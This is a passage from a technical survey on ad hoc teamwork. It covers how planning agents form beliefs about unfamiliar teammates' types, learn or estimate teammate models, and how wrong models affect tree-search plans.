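On the 20×20 grid, with teammates that gradually tighten a circle around the prey, the team took 27.83 steps on average to catch it when the agent did not know the teammates' type at the start. When the agent did know, the team took 26.14 steps according to this part of the paper, but an earlier part gives 24.39 for what appears to be the same case. Not knowing the type therefore added about 6 or 14 per cent to the number of steps, depending on which figure is correct. Either increase is small compared with the number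 of steps saved by planning instead of copying the teammates, which took more than 170 steps.

A chase of this length gives the agent more than 80 teammate actions to learn from. The two deterministic types are easy to rule out, but the two random ones are harder to tell apart because they can make the same moves. In the example position, the type that sometimes takes a longer path makes its most likely move with probability 0.879, and the circle-tightening type makes the same move with probability 0.596. If all three teammates were of the longer-path type and always in positions like this, the agent would need about eight steps on average to go from even odds to 99 to 1. The agent can't distinguish the two types in positions where both have the same single possible move.

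In the second test, each teammate could be of any type, which made 64 possible teams. On the 20×20 grid, the agent caught the prey in 20.19 steps on average, compared with 96.32 for an agent that picked one of the four types at random and copied it. Barrett and colleagues did not test a planner that knew the actual mix, so it is unknown how many steps the uncertainty added. Value iteration was infeasible even on the smallest grid, because it would have needed a separate solution for each of the 64 teams.

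Zhu and Lin's later experiments went up to 50 agents on a 32×32 grid, with 818 possible goals for each of the other 49. Treating the agents' goals as independent required storing about 40,000 probabilities, whereas listing every combination would have required 818⁴⁹. But Monte Carlo tree search, with only 100 rollouts per move, averaged a penalised path length of 119 against the mostly goal-directed opponents, worse than the 75 averaged by a simple rule. The rule rejects any move that could cause a collision, takes the shortest path otherwise, and treats an agent that has stopped for long enough as an obstacle.

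The rule also beat Monte Carlo tree search against these opponents in all four smaller settings, which had between two and 20 agents. The search had only 30 to 80 rollouts per move, and a cautious rule suits a task that mostly involves avoiding others. It would not suit foraging, because a forager that stayed out of its teammates' way would never lift a heavy item. Still, the result shows that search can require a lot of computation even when representing the belief requires little.

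### Hidden states and unseen actions

So far, the agent has been able to see the whole state and every action. If it can see only nearby cells, it may not know where a teammate is or what that teammate has been doing. The agent also needs to know what the teammate has seen, because a teammate that has spotted the prey will behave differently from one of the same type that has not. The belief must therefore cover the state, each teammate's type and each teammate's history of actions and observations. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, so exact updates soon become infeasible.

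*Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (Schwartz, Kurniawati and Hutter, 2023) presents POTMMCP, a planner for problems where the teammates' types are uncertain. The planner represents its belief as a collection of particles, each a complete guess about the situation. In one particle, a teammate might be behind a wall, have a particular type and have seen the prey two steps ago. If the teammate has a certain type in 60 of 100 particles, the planner gives that type a probability of 0.6.

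Each rollout starts from a randomly drawn particle. The simulated teammate acts according to the type and history in the particle, and the simulator returns a new state and observations for each agent. The search extends the teammate's history and stores the updated particle in the next node. As in BAMCP, the nodes represent histories, but these contain only the planning agent's own actions and observations, so teammate actions that give the agent the same observation lead to the same node.

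After the agent acts in the real world, the node that matches its observation becomes the new root, and the particles stored there become the new belief. If too few particles are stored there, the planner simulates more from the previous belief and keeps those that reproduce the observation.

### The meta-policy

POTMMCP guides its search with PUCT, as AlphaZero does, but it does not train a neural network to supply the priors. It reuses a set of existing policies, typically the same ones that serve as teammate types. Before the first episode, it simulates every pairing of policies, 1,000 times each in the experiments, and records the average return. The meta-policy then assigns a probability to each policy π that the agent could follow with a given type of teammate:

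P(π | type) ∝ exp( U(π, type) / τ )

U is the recorded average return, and τ controls how strongly the meta-policy favours the best policy. If two policies had average returns of 0.9 and 0.4 with a given teammate type, τ = 0.25 would give them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

At the start of each rollout, the planner draws one of these policies to suit the teammate type in the particle. Each node's prior is the average of the action probabilities given by the policies drawn in the rollouts that reached it. The prior reflects a single guess about the teammate on the node's first visit and improves as more rollouts pass through. The drawn policy also estimates the value of a new node, so the planner doesn't have to simulate the rest of the episode. The planner mixes the prior with a uniform distribution so that no action is excluded. Schwartz and colleagues prove that, with this mixing, the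 search converges to the Bayes-optimal plan, provided that the teammates' policies are in the set and do not change.

Adding a new type requires simulating its pairings but no training. However, the priors can be no better than the policies in the set, and a misleading prior makes the search take longer.

### Results under partial observability

Schwartz and colleagues tested POTMMCP on a driving task, a game in which an evader tries to reach safety without being seen by a pursuer, and predator-prey tasks with two and four predators. The largest task had about 10¹⁴ states and 10⁸ possible observations. Each task had four or five teammate or opponent types, all trained neural networks, and the planner had between 0.1 and 20 seconds per move.

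With equal planning time, POTMMCP earned higher returns than two versions of I-POMCP-PF in every task. I-POMCP-PF is an earlier planner that the researchers had adapted to handle several types. With 20 seconds per move, POTMMCP searched about 13 steps ahead, while the older planner searched about 5. In two tasks, POTMMCP matched an agent that knew the other agent's type and played the best available policy for that type. It still performed well in two tasks when the number of types rose to 15. The time per rollout does not depend on the number of types, but a larger set of types may need more particles.

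The priors were essential to this result. I-POMCP-PF selects actions with an upper confidence bound and no prior. When the researchers gave it the same value estimates as POTMMCP, it did no better than with random rollouts, and sometimes did worse. The estimates for different actions were so close that random variation between rollouts hid the differences.

In *Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning for Type-Based Reasoning in Large Partially Observable Environments*, Schwartz and Kurniawati compared an earlier version of the planner with an agent that kept the belief and followed the meta-policy but did not search. In predator-prey, adding the belief to the meta-policy greatly improved performance even without search. Each team there consisted of copies of one policy, so an agent that recognised the team could fit in by playing the same policy. In driving, foraging and pursuit-evasion, adding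 the belief without search did not improve performance. The full planner did best overall once it had enough rollouts.

The agent could plan well without identifying its partner's type. On average, it did not become certain of the true type in any task, and in foraging it did not learn the type at all. It still predicted the other agents' actions fairly well in foraging, which suggests that the four types there behaved almost identically in practice, so confusing them would do little harm.

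With particles, the belief can again lose a type permanently. A type with a probability of 1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from a random set of 100 particles. Simulating more particles from that set cannot restore it, even if the type never made a wrong prediction. Schwartz and Kurniawati also found that the belief was sometimes less accurate with 1,000 rollouts per move than with fewer. They attribute this to a cap on how many mismatched particles the program could reject, after which it accepted particles without checking them.

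Some recent work identifies the team without a tree search. *RecBayes* also treats the task as unknown, and tests whether the agent can recognise the team, the task or both. In *ReCollab* (2025), a language model classifies a single teammate from a summary of its behaviour, such as how often it takes each action and how long it stays in one place. The agent then follows a policy prepared for that type. This takes much less computation per move than thousands of rollouts, but the agent acts on one best guess. If the teammate has a 0.55 probability of being a helper and 0.45 of being a wanderer, the agent acts as though it were certainly a helper. A planner that samples from the belief would still consider the 45 per cent chance of waiting at the heavy item for nothing.

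## Where teammate models come from

The agent can only form beliefs over teammate models it already has, so its plan depends on where those models came from. In the most demanding case, a designer writes a complete rule for every type of teammate. The agent can also start with little more than the teammate's goal, the least demanding case, and work out the teammate's likely behaviour by planning as if it were the teammate.

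### Hand-written predators

Barrett and colleagues designed their four pursuit predators to treat their teammates differently. The greedy predator reacts to its teammates only when one is about to block its next step. The teammate-aware predator uses A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, to plan its whole route around its teammates, and expects them to move out of its way when necessary. One random predator tightens a circle around the prey and picks a new destination at every step, so even a perfect model of it cannot predict where it will head next.

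Rules like these require no data, but a designer thinking about ad hoc teamwork may write teammates that are unusually easy to work with. Barrett and colleagues therefore also used predators that computer science students wrote for a course assignment. The students had to build a team that caught the prey quickly, and nobody had mentioned ad hoc teamwork to them. One class supplied 29 teams of widely varying quality, and an earlier class supplied the best 12 of its 41.

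When the ad hoc agent joined the 29 student teams on a 20×20 grid, it planned with only the four hand-written models. Its teams caught the prey an average of 13.36 times in 500 steps, compared with 9.97 when the agent ran the program of the student predator it had replaced. Planning with the wrong models therefore raised captures by about a third, although planning with the students' actual programs raised them further.

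The four hand-written models predicted the students' moves poorly. For the 29 teams, they scored 0.098 on Barrett and colleagues' scale, where 1 means exactly right and 0 means no better than giving every action the same probability. Still, a rough idea of how predators close in on the prey was apparently enough to improve on the students' own play.

### Decision trees learned from past teams

In *Learning Teammate Models for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2012), Barrett, Stone and colleagues presented what they describe as the first ad hoc agent to learn its teammate models by itself. The agent records what each predator in past teams did in each situation and trains a decision tree for each type of team. The 2016 article uses the same approach in PLASTIC-Model, its name for the pursuit planner combined with the models and belief.

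A decision tree groups recorded moves using a series of tests on the situation, such as whether the predator is beside the prey, so that each leaf holds the moves made in similar situations. If 900 of the 1,000 moves at a leaf went east, the model can give "east" a probability of 0.9.

The trees use 16 features. Eight are the coordinates of the prey and the other three predators relative to the predator being modelled. Four show whether each cell beside the prey is occupied. The other four are the predator's number in its team, whether it is beside the prey, and its last two actions. The number matters if a team gives its members different roles. The past actions help because a few student predators kept an internal state, such as a chosen destination, that an observer cannot see.

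The agent watched each type of team for 50,000 steps. With four predators per team, that gave 200,000 examples for each tree. Barrett and colleagues also tried other learning methods, including support vector machines and nearest neighbours, but decision trees offered the best combination of accuracy and training time. All training finished before the agent met its team, and only the belief changed during play.

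In the 2016 tests with the 29 student teams, the planner caught the prey most often when it had the team's true program. It did next best with a tree learned from that same team, when the agent knew which tree to use. It did slightly worse when choosing among all 29 trees, and worse again when choosing among the 28 trees of the other teams. Copying the teammates came last. All these differences were statistically significant.

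Predictions were only slightly more accurate when the current team had been observed before. The full set of 29 trees, which included the current team's, scored 0.301 on the prediction scale, and the 28 trees of other teams scored 0.280. Both scores are about three times that of the hand-written models.

Better predictions did not always lead to faster captures, however. In 2012, Barrett and colleagues gave the agent the 29 trees and placed it with the 12 teams from the earlier class. The agent did slightly but significantly better with the hand-written models than with the trees, although in the 2016 article the trees' prediction score for these teams is about twice as high (0.318 against 0.156). The two results are only loosely comparable, because the predators in the 2012 tests sometimes failed to move, up to a fifth of the time, to imitate worn-out robots.

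### Adding a few observations of the new team

An agent may get to watch its new team briefly before joining in. A hundred steps of observation are too few to train a good decision tree, but they can show which past teams are worth learning from. TwoStageTransfer, an algorithm from the 2012 paper, uses these observations to decide how much weight to give each past team's data.

The algorithm adds each past team's data separately to the new observations at ten different weights, and checks which weight best predicts new observations held back from training. It then ranks the past teams by their best weights and adds them one at a time, choosing each weight again given the data already included. Finally, it trains one tree on the weighted mixture.

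With 28 past teams and ten possible weights for each, there are 10²⁸ mixtures. TwoStageTransfer tests only 560 of them, 280 in each stage, so it may miss the best one. In 2012, Barrett and colleagues also limited the mixture to the five most helpful teams, because training on all of them could take more than 4 gigabytes of memory.

In the 2016 tests, the agent had observed its current team for 100 steps. TwoStageTransfer led to significantly more captures than three other transfer methods. Adding the tree it learned to the 28 trees of past teams also gave significantly better results than using those 28 alone. Cutting the observations to ten steps made no significant difference, and Barrett and colleagues conclude that ten steps are enough for a useful model.

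The 2012 results are less encouraging about such small samples. With ten observed steps, 13 of 1,000 chases had not ended after 10,000 steps, and with 100 observed steps, 12 had not. The 2016 tests counted captures within 500 steps, so a chase that never ended could add at most 500 steps to the total and would barely affect the average. Even with 1,000 observed steps, inaccurate transferred models caused a few very long chases. Planning with both the transferred tree and a tree trained only on the new team worked better than using either alone.

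### Neural networks that imitate a planner

Decision trees rely on features that a designer has chosen. Czechowski and Oliehoek instead trained convolutional neural networks, which can pick out spatial patterns in a map. Each of their cleaning robots uses tree search, with networks in its simulator that predict the other robots' actions.

Training proceeds in rounds. At first, every robot assumes that its teammates follow a simple rule and head for places with many tasks nearby. The robots run simulated episodes, and the program records what each one does in each state. It trains a network on each robot's record, then puts the new networks into one robot's simulator. The next round updates a different robot's simulator.

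The method corrected wrong predictions in a test with two robots and eight cleaning tasks. Each robot expected the other to clean the locations with two tasks, so both went to the locations with one. They completed about 5.5 tasks on average. After one robot learned how the other actually behaved, the average rose to about 7.9 and stayed there. Each round used 320 episodes of ten steps, or 3,200 examples per robot.

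Four robots on a larger map with 22 tasks made a similar mistake by crowding towards the biggest piles. After training, they spread out in different directions and came close to the best possible result. Czechowski and Oliehoek chose these maps because they expected the simple rule to fail there. They write that the rule is already close to optimal on more ordinary maps.

Only one robot may update its teammate model at a time, because robots that update together can keep choosing the same pile. Suppose there are two equal piles and each robot expects the other to go left, so both go right. If both learn from this, each then expects the other to go right, so both go left, and the cycle can continue forever. If only one learns, it goes left while the other still goes right, and the team cleans both piles.

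Czechowski and Oliehoek prove that if updates are made one at a time, the team's expected reward never falls and the process eventually stops at a Nash equilibrium, where no robot can improve the result by changing its behaviour alone. The team might still do better if several robots changed together. The proof assumes that the networks copy the robots perfectly and that each search is long enough to find the best response. When new tasks appeared at random, either assumption could fail, and training for more than three rounds sometimes made the results worse.

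An ad hoc agent cannot tell unfamiliar teammates when to adapt. The agent can still observe them, train the networks and plan its response if their behaviour is fixed, but the guarantee no longer applies if they are learning at the same time.

### Known rules with unknown parameters

Sometimes a designer knows the form of a teammate's rule but not the values of its parameters. For example, the designer might know that a forager always walks to the farthest item it can see, but not how far it can see. Trying ten values for each of three such parameters would turn one type into 1,000. Albrecht and Stone instead keep one type and estimate its parameters during play.

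They use four types of forager. Two are leaders, which choose items for themselves:

- One heads for the farthest visible item.
- The other heads for the visible item with the highest level below its own, or the highest-level item if none is below its own.

The other two are followers, which choose another agent and go to the item they think that agent would choose:

- One follows the farthest visible agent and assumes it heads for the farthest item.
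- The other follows the visible agent with the highest level above its own, or the farthest agent if there is none, and assumes it chooses items by level.

Followers that see agents but no items walk towards the chosen agent. Each type's unknown parameters are its skill level and the radius and angle of its field of view. A forager without a target moves at random. If it has a target, its model assigns about 96 per cent probability to the next step towards the target and about 1 per cent to each of the other four actions. Because these four probabilities are not zero, a wrong parameter estimate cannot permanently rule out the correct type.

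If a teammate of the type that prefers the farthest item walks towards an item six cells away and ignores another nine cells away, it probably cannot see the more distant one. The range of its view may be too short or the angle too narrow, so the evidence about either parameter depends on the value of the other.

Albrecht and Stone compare three ways of estimating the parameters. Two of them, approximate gradient ascent and approximate Bayesian updating, treat each parameter separately. Gradient ascent tests five values of a parameter, fits a smooth curve to the probability of the latest action under each value, and moves the estimate uphill on that curve. It keeps no record of evidence from earlier actions. Bayesian updating fits the same kind of curve but multiplies its current belief about the parameter by it, so earlier evidence still counts.

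Exact global optimisation looks for the combination of parameters p that makes the whole series of observed actions most probable:

F(p) = P(a₁ | p) · P(a₂ | p) · … · P(aₜ | p)

Here a₁ to aₜ are the teammate's actions so far, and each probability also depends on the type and the history up to that action. Despite its name, the method tests only ten combinations rather than all of them, using the earlier results to choose which to try next.

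Changing a parameter estimate also affects the simulated teammate's memory. A forager, for example, remembers its current destination, which it may have chosen because of how far it could see. After a change, the program may therefore have to replay the observed history with the new parameters before it can predict the teammate's next action.

The researchers ran 500 random instances in each of their two foraging worlds, with a limit of 100 steps in the smaller world and 150 in the larger. With the correct parameters for the true type, the team collected every item in 98 per cent of instances in the smaller world and 79 per cent in the larger. With fixed random parameters, the figures fell to 71 and 41 per cent. The failures were often endless loops in which wrong predictions kept leading the agent to repeat the same useless actions.

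The estimators differed widely in speed and in how well they helped the agent identify the type. The table shows the time to update one type and the average probability the agent gave the true type at the end of an instance in the smaller world. The agent starts with a probability of 0.25 for each type.

| Parameters | Seconds per update | Final probability of the true type |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, random | none | 0.314 |
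| Gradient ascent | 0.03 | 0.313 |
| Bayesian updating | 0.05 | 0.401 |
| Global optimisation, 10 tests | about 1 | 0.482 |
| Fixed, correct for the true type | none | 0.975 |

The three estimators ranked in the same order by completion rate. With more than ten tests, global optimisation approached the completion rate for correct parameters, but 20 tests took 2.3 seconds per update. Albrecht and Stone consider Bayesian updating the best compromise. Its estimates of individual parameters were also more accurate on average than those of global optimisation. Global optimisation still did better in the task because it found the right combination of parameters more often.

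Updating the estimate for one type per step worked about as well as updating all four, with a quarter of the computation. The best way to choose that type was a bandit rule like the one in UCT, which treated each type as an arm and the change in its estimate as the reward. Choosing types according to the current belief usually did worse, because the belief often concentrated on a wrong type early and the true type then received few updates.

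### Treating the teammate as a planner

If the designer knows a teammate's goal but not how it chooses actions, the agent can assume that the teammate plans sensibly and compute what it would do. The teammate may be planning around the agent too, so the agent has to decide where this reasoning stops. Level-k reasoning, a model from behavioural economics, starts with a simple level-0 behaviour. A level-1 agent plans its best response to level 0, a level-2 agent to level 1, and so on.

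The obvious way to do this in tree search is to run a search for the teammate inside every simulated step, which multiplies the computation. A search with 300 rollouts of nine steps simulates 2,700 steps. If another search of the same size chooses one teammate's action at each of those steps, the total is 2,700², or about 7.3 million. A third level raises it to almost 20 billion, and each additional teammate adds its own searches. Czechowski and Oliehoek trained their networks partly to avoid this computation.

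In *Scalable and Safe Multi-Agent Coordination with Reconstructed Level-k Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid nesting by planning the levels in sequence. Their simulated vehicles cross a junction without traffic lights. Each vehicle first receives a cautious level-0 path, computed as if the others kept a constant speed. Level-1 vehicles plan around these paths, and level-2 vehicles plan around the predicted behaviour of level-1 vehicles. The total computation is therefore the sum of the searches rather than their product. For eight vehicles with 15 actions each, 300 rollouts and nine steps, they count about 320,000 operations, compared with about 10⁸⁵ for checking every joint plan.

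The drawback is that a plan computed in advance stays the same whatever the searching agent tries in a rollout. That may be acceptable for a few seconds at a junction, but the pursuit predators change their moves a great deal in response to the ad hoc agent.

With eight vehicles, ordinary Monte Carlo tree search had a collision rate of 21.6 per cent and took 117 milliseconds per decision. The level-k planner had no collisions and took 61 milliseconds, using 300 rollouts instead of 1,000. It also discarded unsafe actions before searching, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the level-k predictions alone. Every vehicle ran the same method, so the experiment tested coordination within a designed team rather than ad hoc teamwork.

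Strangers may also differ in how far ahead they plan. *Decentralized Inference via Capability Type Structures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Jin, Hong and colleagues, 2023) treats this planning depth as the teammate's type. An agent that can plan four steps ahead can work out what a teammate who plans two steps ahead would do, but not what one who plans six steps ahead would do.

The agent infers a teammate's search depth from its actions. Suppose depths of two and four are equally likely. In the current position, a search of depth two finds one best action, while a search of depth four finds that action and another equally good one. A teammate searching to depth two would take the shared action with probability 1, and one searching to depth four would take it with probability 0.5. If the teammate takes it, the agent's belief in depth two rises to two thirds. Even if the teammate plans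 more deeply than the agent, the agent can only compare depths it can simulate. The method avoided some failures of agents that ignored differences in search depth, in small constructed games and in a cooperative version of draughts.

### Estimating what a partner can do

A household robot may know that its partner wants the kitchen tidy but not whether the partner can lift a heavy pan. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes each partner by a list of yes-or-no capabilities. The list stays useful when the pair changes tasks, unlike a policy for one task.

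After each task, the program draws 500 possible lists of the partner's capabilities and plans how the pair would have done the task under each. It keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened. If 80 per cent of the lists it has kept so far include "can chop", it gives that capability a probability of 0.8, and it assumes the partner has every capability whose probability is above 0.5. For the next task, it plans actions for both partners but carries out only its own.

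The researchers used Monte Carlo tree search for this planning in a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The partner had ten possible capabilities, such as handling tomatoes or delivering a dish. After five tasks with simulated partners, the program was wrong about roughly two of the ten, and it assigned the partner far fewer actions the partner couldn't perform than a planner that assumed the partner had all ten capabilities.

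Knowing the partner's abilities was not enough to predict its actions, because a recipe can often be completed in several equally good ways and the program could not tell which one the partner preferred. For two of the three kinds of partner, the share of the agent's actions that the partner had to correct barely changed as the estimates of the partner's abilities improved.

People were harder still to model. Fifteen participants played 225 games under artificial restrictions, and the program tried to infer those restrictions from the recordings. It got 46 to 75 per cent of the capabilities wrong, depending on the restrictions, whereas random guessing would get about half wrong. Human players often chose a different route from the planner's, so the program rejected correct lists of capabilities.

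Tisnikar and colleagues then compared each recording with up to 50 different plans from the search tree for each list, and kept a list if any of its plans was close to the recording. The error fell to between 27 and 39 per cent. Nobody played with an agent that used these improved estimates, so their effect on teamwork with people is unknown.

The number of joint actions also limits the method because it grows exponentially with team size. Two cooks with 11 actions each have 120 useful joint actions, excluding the one in which both stand still, and three cooks would have 1,330. Tisnikar and colleagues acknowledge that this growth makes the method impractical to use directly with larger teams.

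## What a wrong teammate model does to the plan

Tree search can misjudge an action because it ran too few rollouts (sampling error) or because its teammate model is wrong (model error). Adding rollouts reduces sampling error but does not remove model error.

### More rollouts of the wrong team

A forager can collect a small item alone for a reward of 0.55, or try to load a heavy item with a teammate for a reward of 1. The forager's model gives the teammate a 0.65 chance of helping, but the true chance is 0.3. The small item is therefore the better choice, but a forager planning with this model would choose the heavy one.

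With ten rollouts of the heavy item, the planner's estimate exceeds 0.55 in about 75 per cent of searches, and it wrongly chooses that item. In the other 25 per cent, sampling error lowers the estimate enough for it to make the right choice. With 100 rollouts, it makes the wrong choice about 98 per cent of the time, and its average real reward falls from 0.36 to 0.31. The extra rollouts bring its estimate closer to 0.65, which is the heavy item's value with the modelled teammate rather than the real one.

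The 2011 pursuit study by Barrett and colleagues allows a comparison of the two errors. On the 5×5 grid, the agent joined three teammate-aware predators but modeled them as greedy. The table gives the average number of steps to capture.

| Agent's method | Right model | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 5.66 | 9.92 |
| UCT | 5.92 | 9.97 |
| Copying the supposed teammates | 7.41 | 13.75 |

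Value iteration has no sampling error, so the 4.26 extra steps it took were due entirely to the wrong model. Using UCT instead added only 0.05 steps. More rollouts could not have helped much, because they would only have brought UCT closer to value iteration's plan. Planning with a model of the wrong team also produced worse results than copying the behavior of the right team.

Barrett and colleagues explain that the reverse mistake hurts performance because a teammate-aware predator expects its partners to move out of its way, and greedy partners do not. Planning for greedy partners when they are teammate-aware probably fails for a similar reason. The agent expects a neighbour to stay in its cell beside the prey, so it heads for another cell, where it may collide with the neighbour, which has moved there to make room.

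With the two random types of predator, using the wrong model did not hurt performance much. Barrett and colleagues suggest that this is because the two types often take the same actions, and because a plan made for random teammates must already allow for unexpected moves. Two example positions in their paper support the first reason. The greedy and teammate-aware predators make different moves in both positions, so a model of one is completely wrong about the other. The two random types make the same move in one position. In the other position their move probabilities differ, but a model of one type would misplace only about 28 per cent of the other's probability.

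### How the error grows with the horizon

The simulation lemma, a standard result, bounds how much a wrong model can distort the value of a plan. Let δ be the most probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. If a teammate goes east with probability 0.70 and north with probability 0.30, and the model predicts 0.75 and 0.25, the model misplaces 0.05 of the probability. When the agent knows the rules of the environment, the error in the predicted next state can't exceed the error in the teammates' predicted actions.

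For a task of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a form of the lemma that amounts to

|predicted value − real value| ≤ δ · H(H − 1) / 2

At each step, the teammate model misplaces a share δ of the probability. This can affect the remaining H − 1 rewards at the first step, H − 2 at the second, and so on, for a total of H(H − 1)/2. The possible error therefore grows roughly with the square of the horizon.

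This sum counts some errors more than once, because a simulated run that has already gone wrong can't go wrong again. Lobel and Parr show that after t steps, the model and reality still agree on at least (1 − δ)ᵗ of the probability. This gives a lower limit on the error, which they prove is the best possible:

H − [1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ] / δ

The table shows both limits for δ = 0.05.

| Horizon | Highest possible return | Original limit on the error | Tight limit |
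|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.25 | 1.97 |
| 20 | 20 | 9.50 | 7.17 |
| 50 | 50 | 61.25 | 31.54 |

At 50 steps, the original limit is higher than any possible return, so it gives no information.

A simple case reaches the tight limit. A team earns 1 per step while one teammate stays at its post. The real teammate never leaves, but the model gives it a 5 per cent chance of leaving for good after each step. Over ten steps the team earns 10, while the model predicts 8.03.

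With several teammates, the errors accumulate. If the agent misplaces 5 per cent of each teammate's probability and the teammates choose independently, it can misplace up to 14 per cent of the joint probability for three teammates and 40 per cent for ten. Over ten steps, the tight limit rises from 1.97 with one teammate to 4.49 with three and 7.52 with ten. *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (2021) derives a related bound for agents that learn in simulation. The bound sums the errors in the models of all the other agents, and part of it multiplies this sum by the rollout length.

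These limits apply to the predicted value of one fixed plan. Lobel and Parr show that the loss from choosing the wrong plan can be up to twice as large, because the model's estimate may be too low for the best plan and too high for the one the agent chooses.

### Why Barrett and colleagues call the error unbounded

In their 2016 article, Barrett and colleagues write that the error of UCT's policy is "unbounded" when the teammate models are imperfect, and that the same is true of value iteration. This is consistent with the simulation lemma, because the lemma assumes a known limit on the model's error, and calling a model imperfect doesn't set one. If δ is 1, the tight limit is H − 1, so the prediction can be wrong about almost the entire return.

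With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, a wrong teammate model can reduce the discounted value by at most 20. The time to capture has no such limit, because a wrong model can keep an agent chasing the prey forever. Some chases in the 2012 experiments had not ended after 10,000 steps.

Even where a bound exists, it may offer little assurance. With a discount factor of 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the tight limit on the value error is 9.7 out of a possible 20. The designer also has to know δ, the largest error over all states and actions. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that this error is hard to measure in practice.

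Another version of the lemma uses the model's average error on recorded data. It adds a second term for the difference between the policy that produced the data and the policy under evaluation, with a coefficient about twice as large. That term matters for models learned from past teams, because the ad hoc agent moves differently from the predator it replaces and can lead its teammates into situations that were rare in the records.

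### How accurate a model has to be

A model error lowers the agent's reward only if it changes the agent's choice. Suppose the small item is worth 0.6. If the teammate's true chance of helping is 0.7 and the model gives 0.95, the forager still correctly chooses the heavy item. If the true chance is 0.55 and the model gives 0.65, the forager wrongly chooses the heavy item, even though the model's error is smaller.

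Barrett and colleagues tested this in 2011 with 12 teams of student-written predators that matched none of the agent's four hand-written models. The agent assumed that all three teammates followed the same model, and it updated its belief about which one after every step. On the 20×20 grid, its teams took an average of 26.47 steps to catch the prey, compared with 37.83 when the agent ran the program of the student predator it had replaced. An agent that stuck to any one of the four models did much worse than the student's program, so being able to switch between wrong models helped.

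On the 5×5 grid, planning with the wrong models gave almost no advantage, taking 10.26 steps against 10.40 for the student's program. A likely reason is that predators on a large grid spend most of the chase approaching the prey, which the hand-written models also do. On a small grid, more depends on which predator takes which cell beside the prey, which the models predict less reliably.

Barrett and colleagues then let the agent learn a fifth model during the chase, a decision tree that predicted a teammate's move from the positions of all the agents. The agent could see where its teammates went but not what they had tried to do, so if a teammate stayed in place, the program recorded both a decision to stay and a blocked move, weighted by their probabilities. It trained one tree for all three teammates, which provided three examples per step, or about 27 by the end of an average chase.

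With the tree, capture took 7.98 steps instead of 10.26. Yet at the last step of a chase, the tree's predictions were correct only 26 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random guess among five moves. The agent relied heavily on the tree, giving it an average weight of 0.67.

Barrett and colleagues believe the tree helped because it widened the range of teammate actions the agent considered. With only the four known models, the agent could get stuck when it repeatedly collided with a teammate it expected to move. A model that sometimes predicted a different action was enough to make the agent try another route.

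If this explanation is correct, a model that predicted random moves might have helped nearly as much. Barrett and colleagues do not report testing this, so it is unclear whether 26 per cent accuracy is enough for good planning. Their result does show that average accuracy is a poor guide to a model's usefulness. A model that is usually right can still fail badly if it makes the same mistake every time the agent returns to the same position.

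### Critical type spaces

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, in *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types*, call a set of types critical if it can trap the agent in a group of states that the agent never leaves and where it never completes the task. Success remains possible in each of these states, because some action has a positive expected payoff both according to the agent's types and in reality.

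In their example, two players must choose the same action, left or right. The teammate alternates, starting with left, but the agent's only hypothesised type for its teammate alternates starting with right. The agent always plays the action it expects from its teammate, so the two always choose opposite actions. Before each move, the agent expects to succeed.

Wrong types are not always critical. Suppose the agent instead has two types, one that always plays right and one that repeats left, right, right. Each predicts this teammate correctly only about half the time. But both correctly predict that the teammate will play right on the second move, so the pair succeed by then at the latest.

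In the first example, every move contradicts the agent's prediction, but its belief has no other type to shift to. An agent's own actions can also prevent it from seeing the error. Suppose every teammate type a forager considers predicts that the teammate will never help with a heavy item, so the forager collects only light ones. The real teammate would help if the forager stood beside a heavy item and waited. Since the forager never waits there, its types may correctly predict everything it observes.

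Albrecht and Ramamoorthy compare the agent with an ideal one that always knows its teammates' types. If the types are not critical and the agent chooses only actions that the ideal agent might also choose, both agents have the same minimum probability of completing the task without discounting. To guarantee the same chance of finishing within any given number of steps, they use the stricter condition that the states can be grouped so that both agents move between groups with the same probabilities.

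Existing software can check this stricter condition, but only if the designer knows the teammates' true types. It can therefore show whether a set of types would work with a known range of teammates, but not whether it will work with teammates whose types are unknown.

### When beliefs converge

If the true type is in the set, starts with a positive probability and stays fixed, an agent that uses Bayes' rule will make arbitrarily accurate predictions over time. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy showed this by extending a theorem of Kalai and Lehrer from game theory.

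An agent can predict its teammate's actions accurately without identifying the teammate's true type. In an example from *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, a teammate of either type cooperates as long as the agent does. If the agent defects, the teammate may start defecting forever, with a probability of 0.1 for one type and 0.5 for the other. An agent that always cooperates therefore predicts its teammate perfectly but never learns which type the teammate is.

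Bayes' rule fails if a teammate switches between types at random. If one type always plays A and the other always plays B, both types get zero probability once the teammate has played both actions. The sum posterior avoids this by adding the probabilities each type gave to the observed actions instead of multiplying them. It converges to how often the teammate uses each type, but only if the types eventually become deterministic and stop choosing the same actions. Otherwise it can be wrong even about a fixed type. If a teammate always plays A and the alternative type plays A half the time, the sum posterior settles at two thirds for the correct type and one third for the wrong one.

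If the teammate's true type is not among the candidates, the agent can become almost certain of a wrong one. Suppose a teammate goes east or north with equal probability. One candidate type goes east with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.9, and both otherwise go north. If the two types start out equally likely, then after ten moves in each direction Bayes' rule gives the first a probability of 99.7 per cent. This high probability shows only that the first type fits the moves better than the second, not that it is correct.

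### Testing whether the types are wrong

To detect this problem, the agent needs a test that evaluates a model without comparing it to other models. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy propose one in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*. It can check a single type or the mixture of types given by the agent's current belief.

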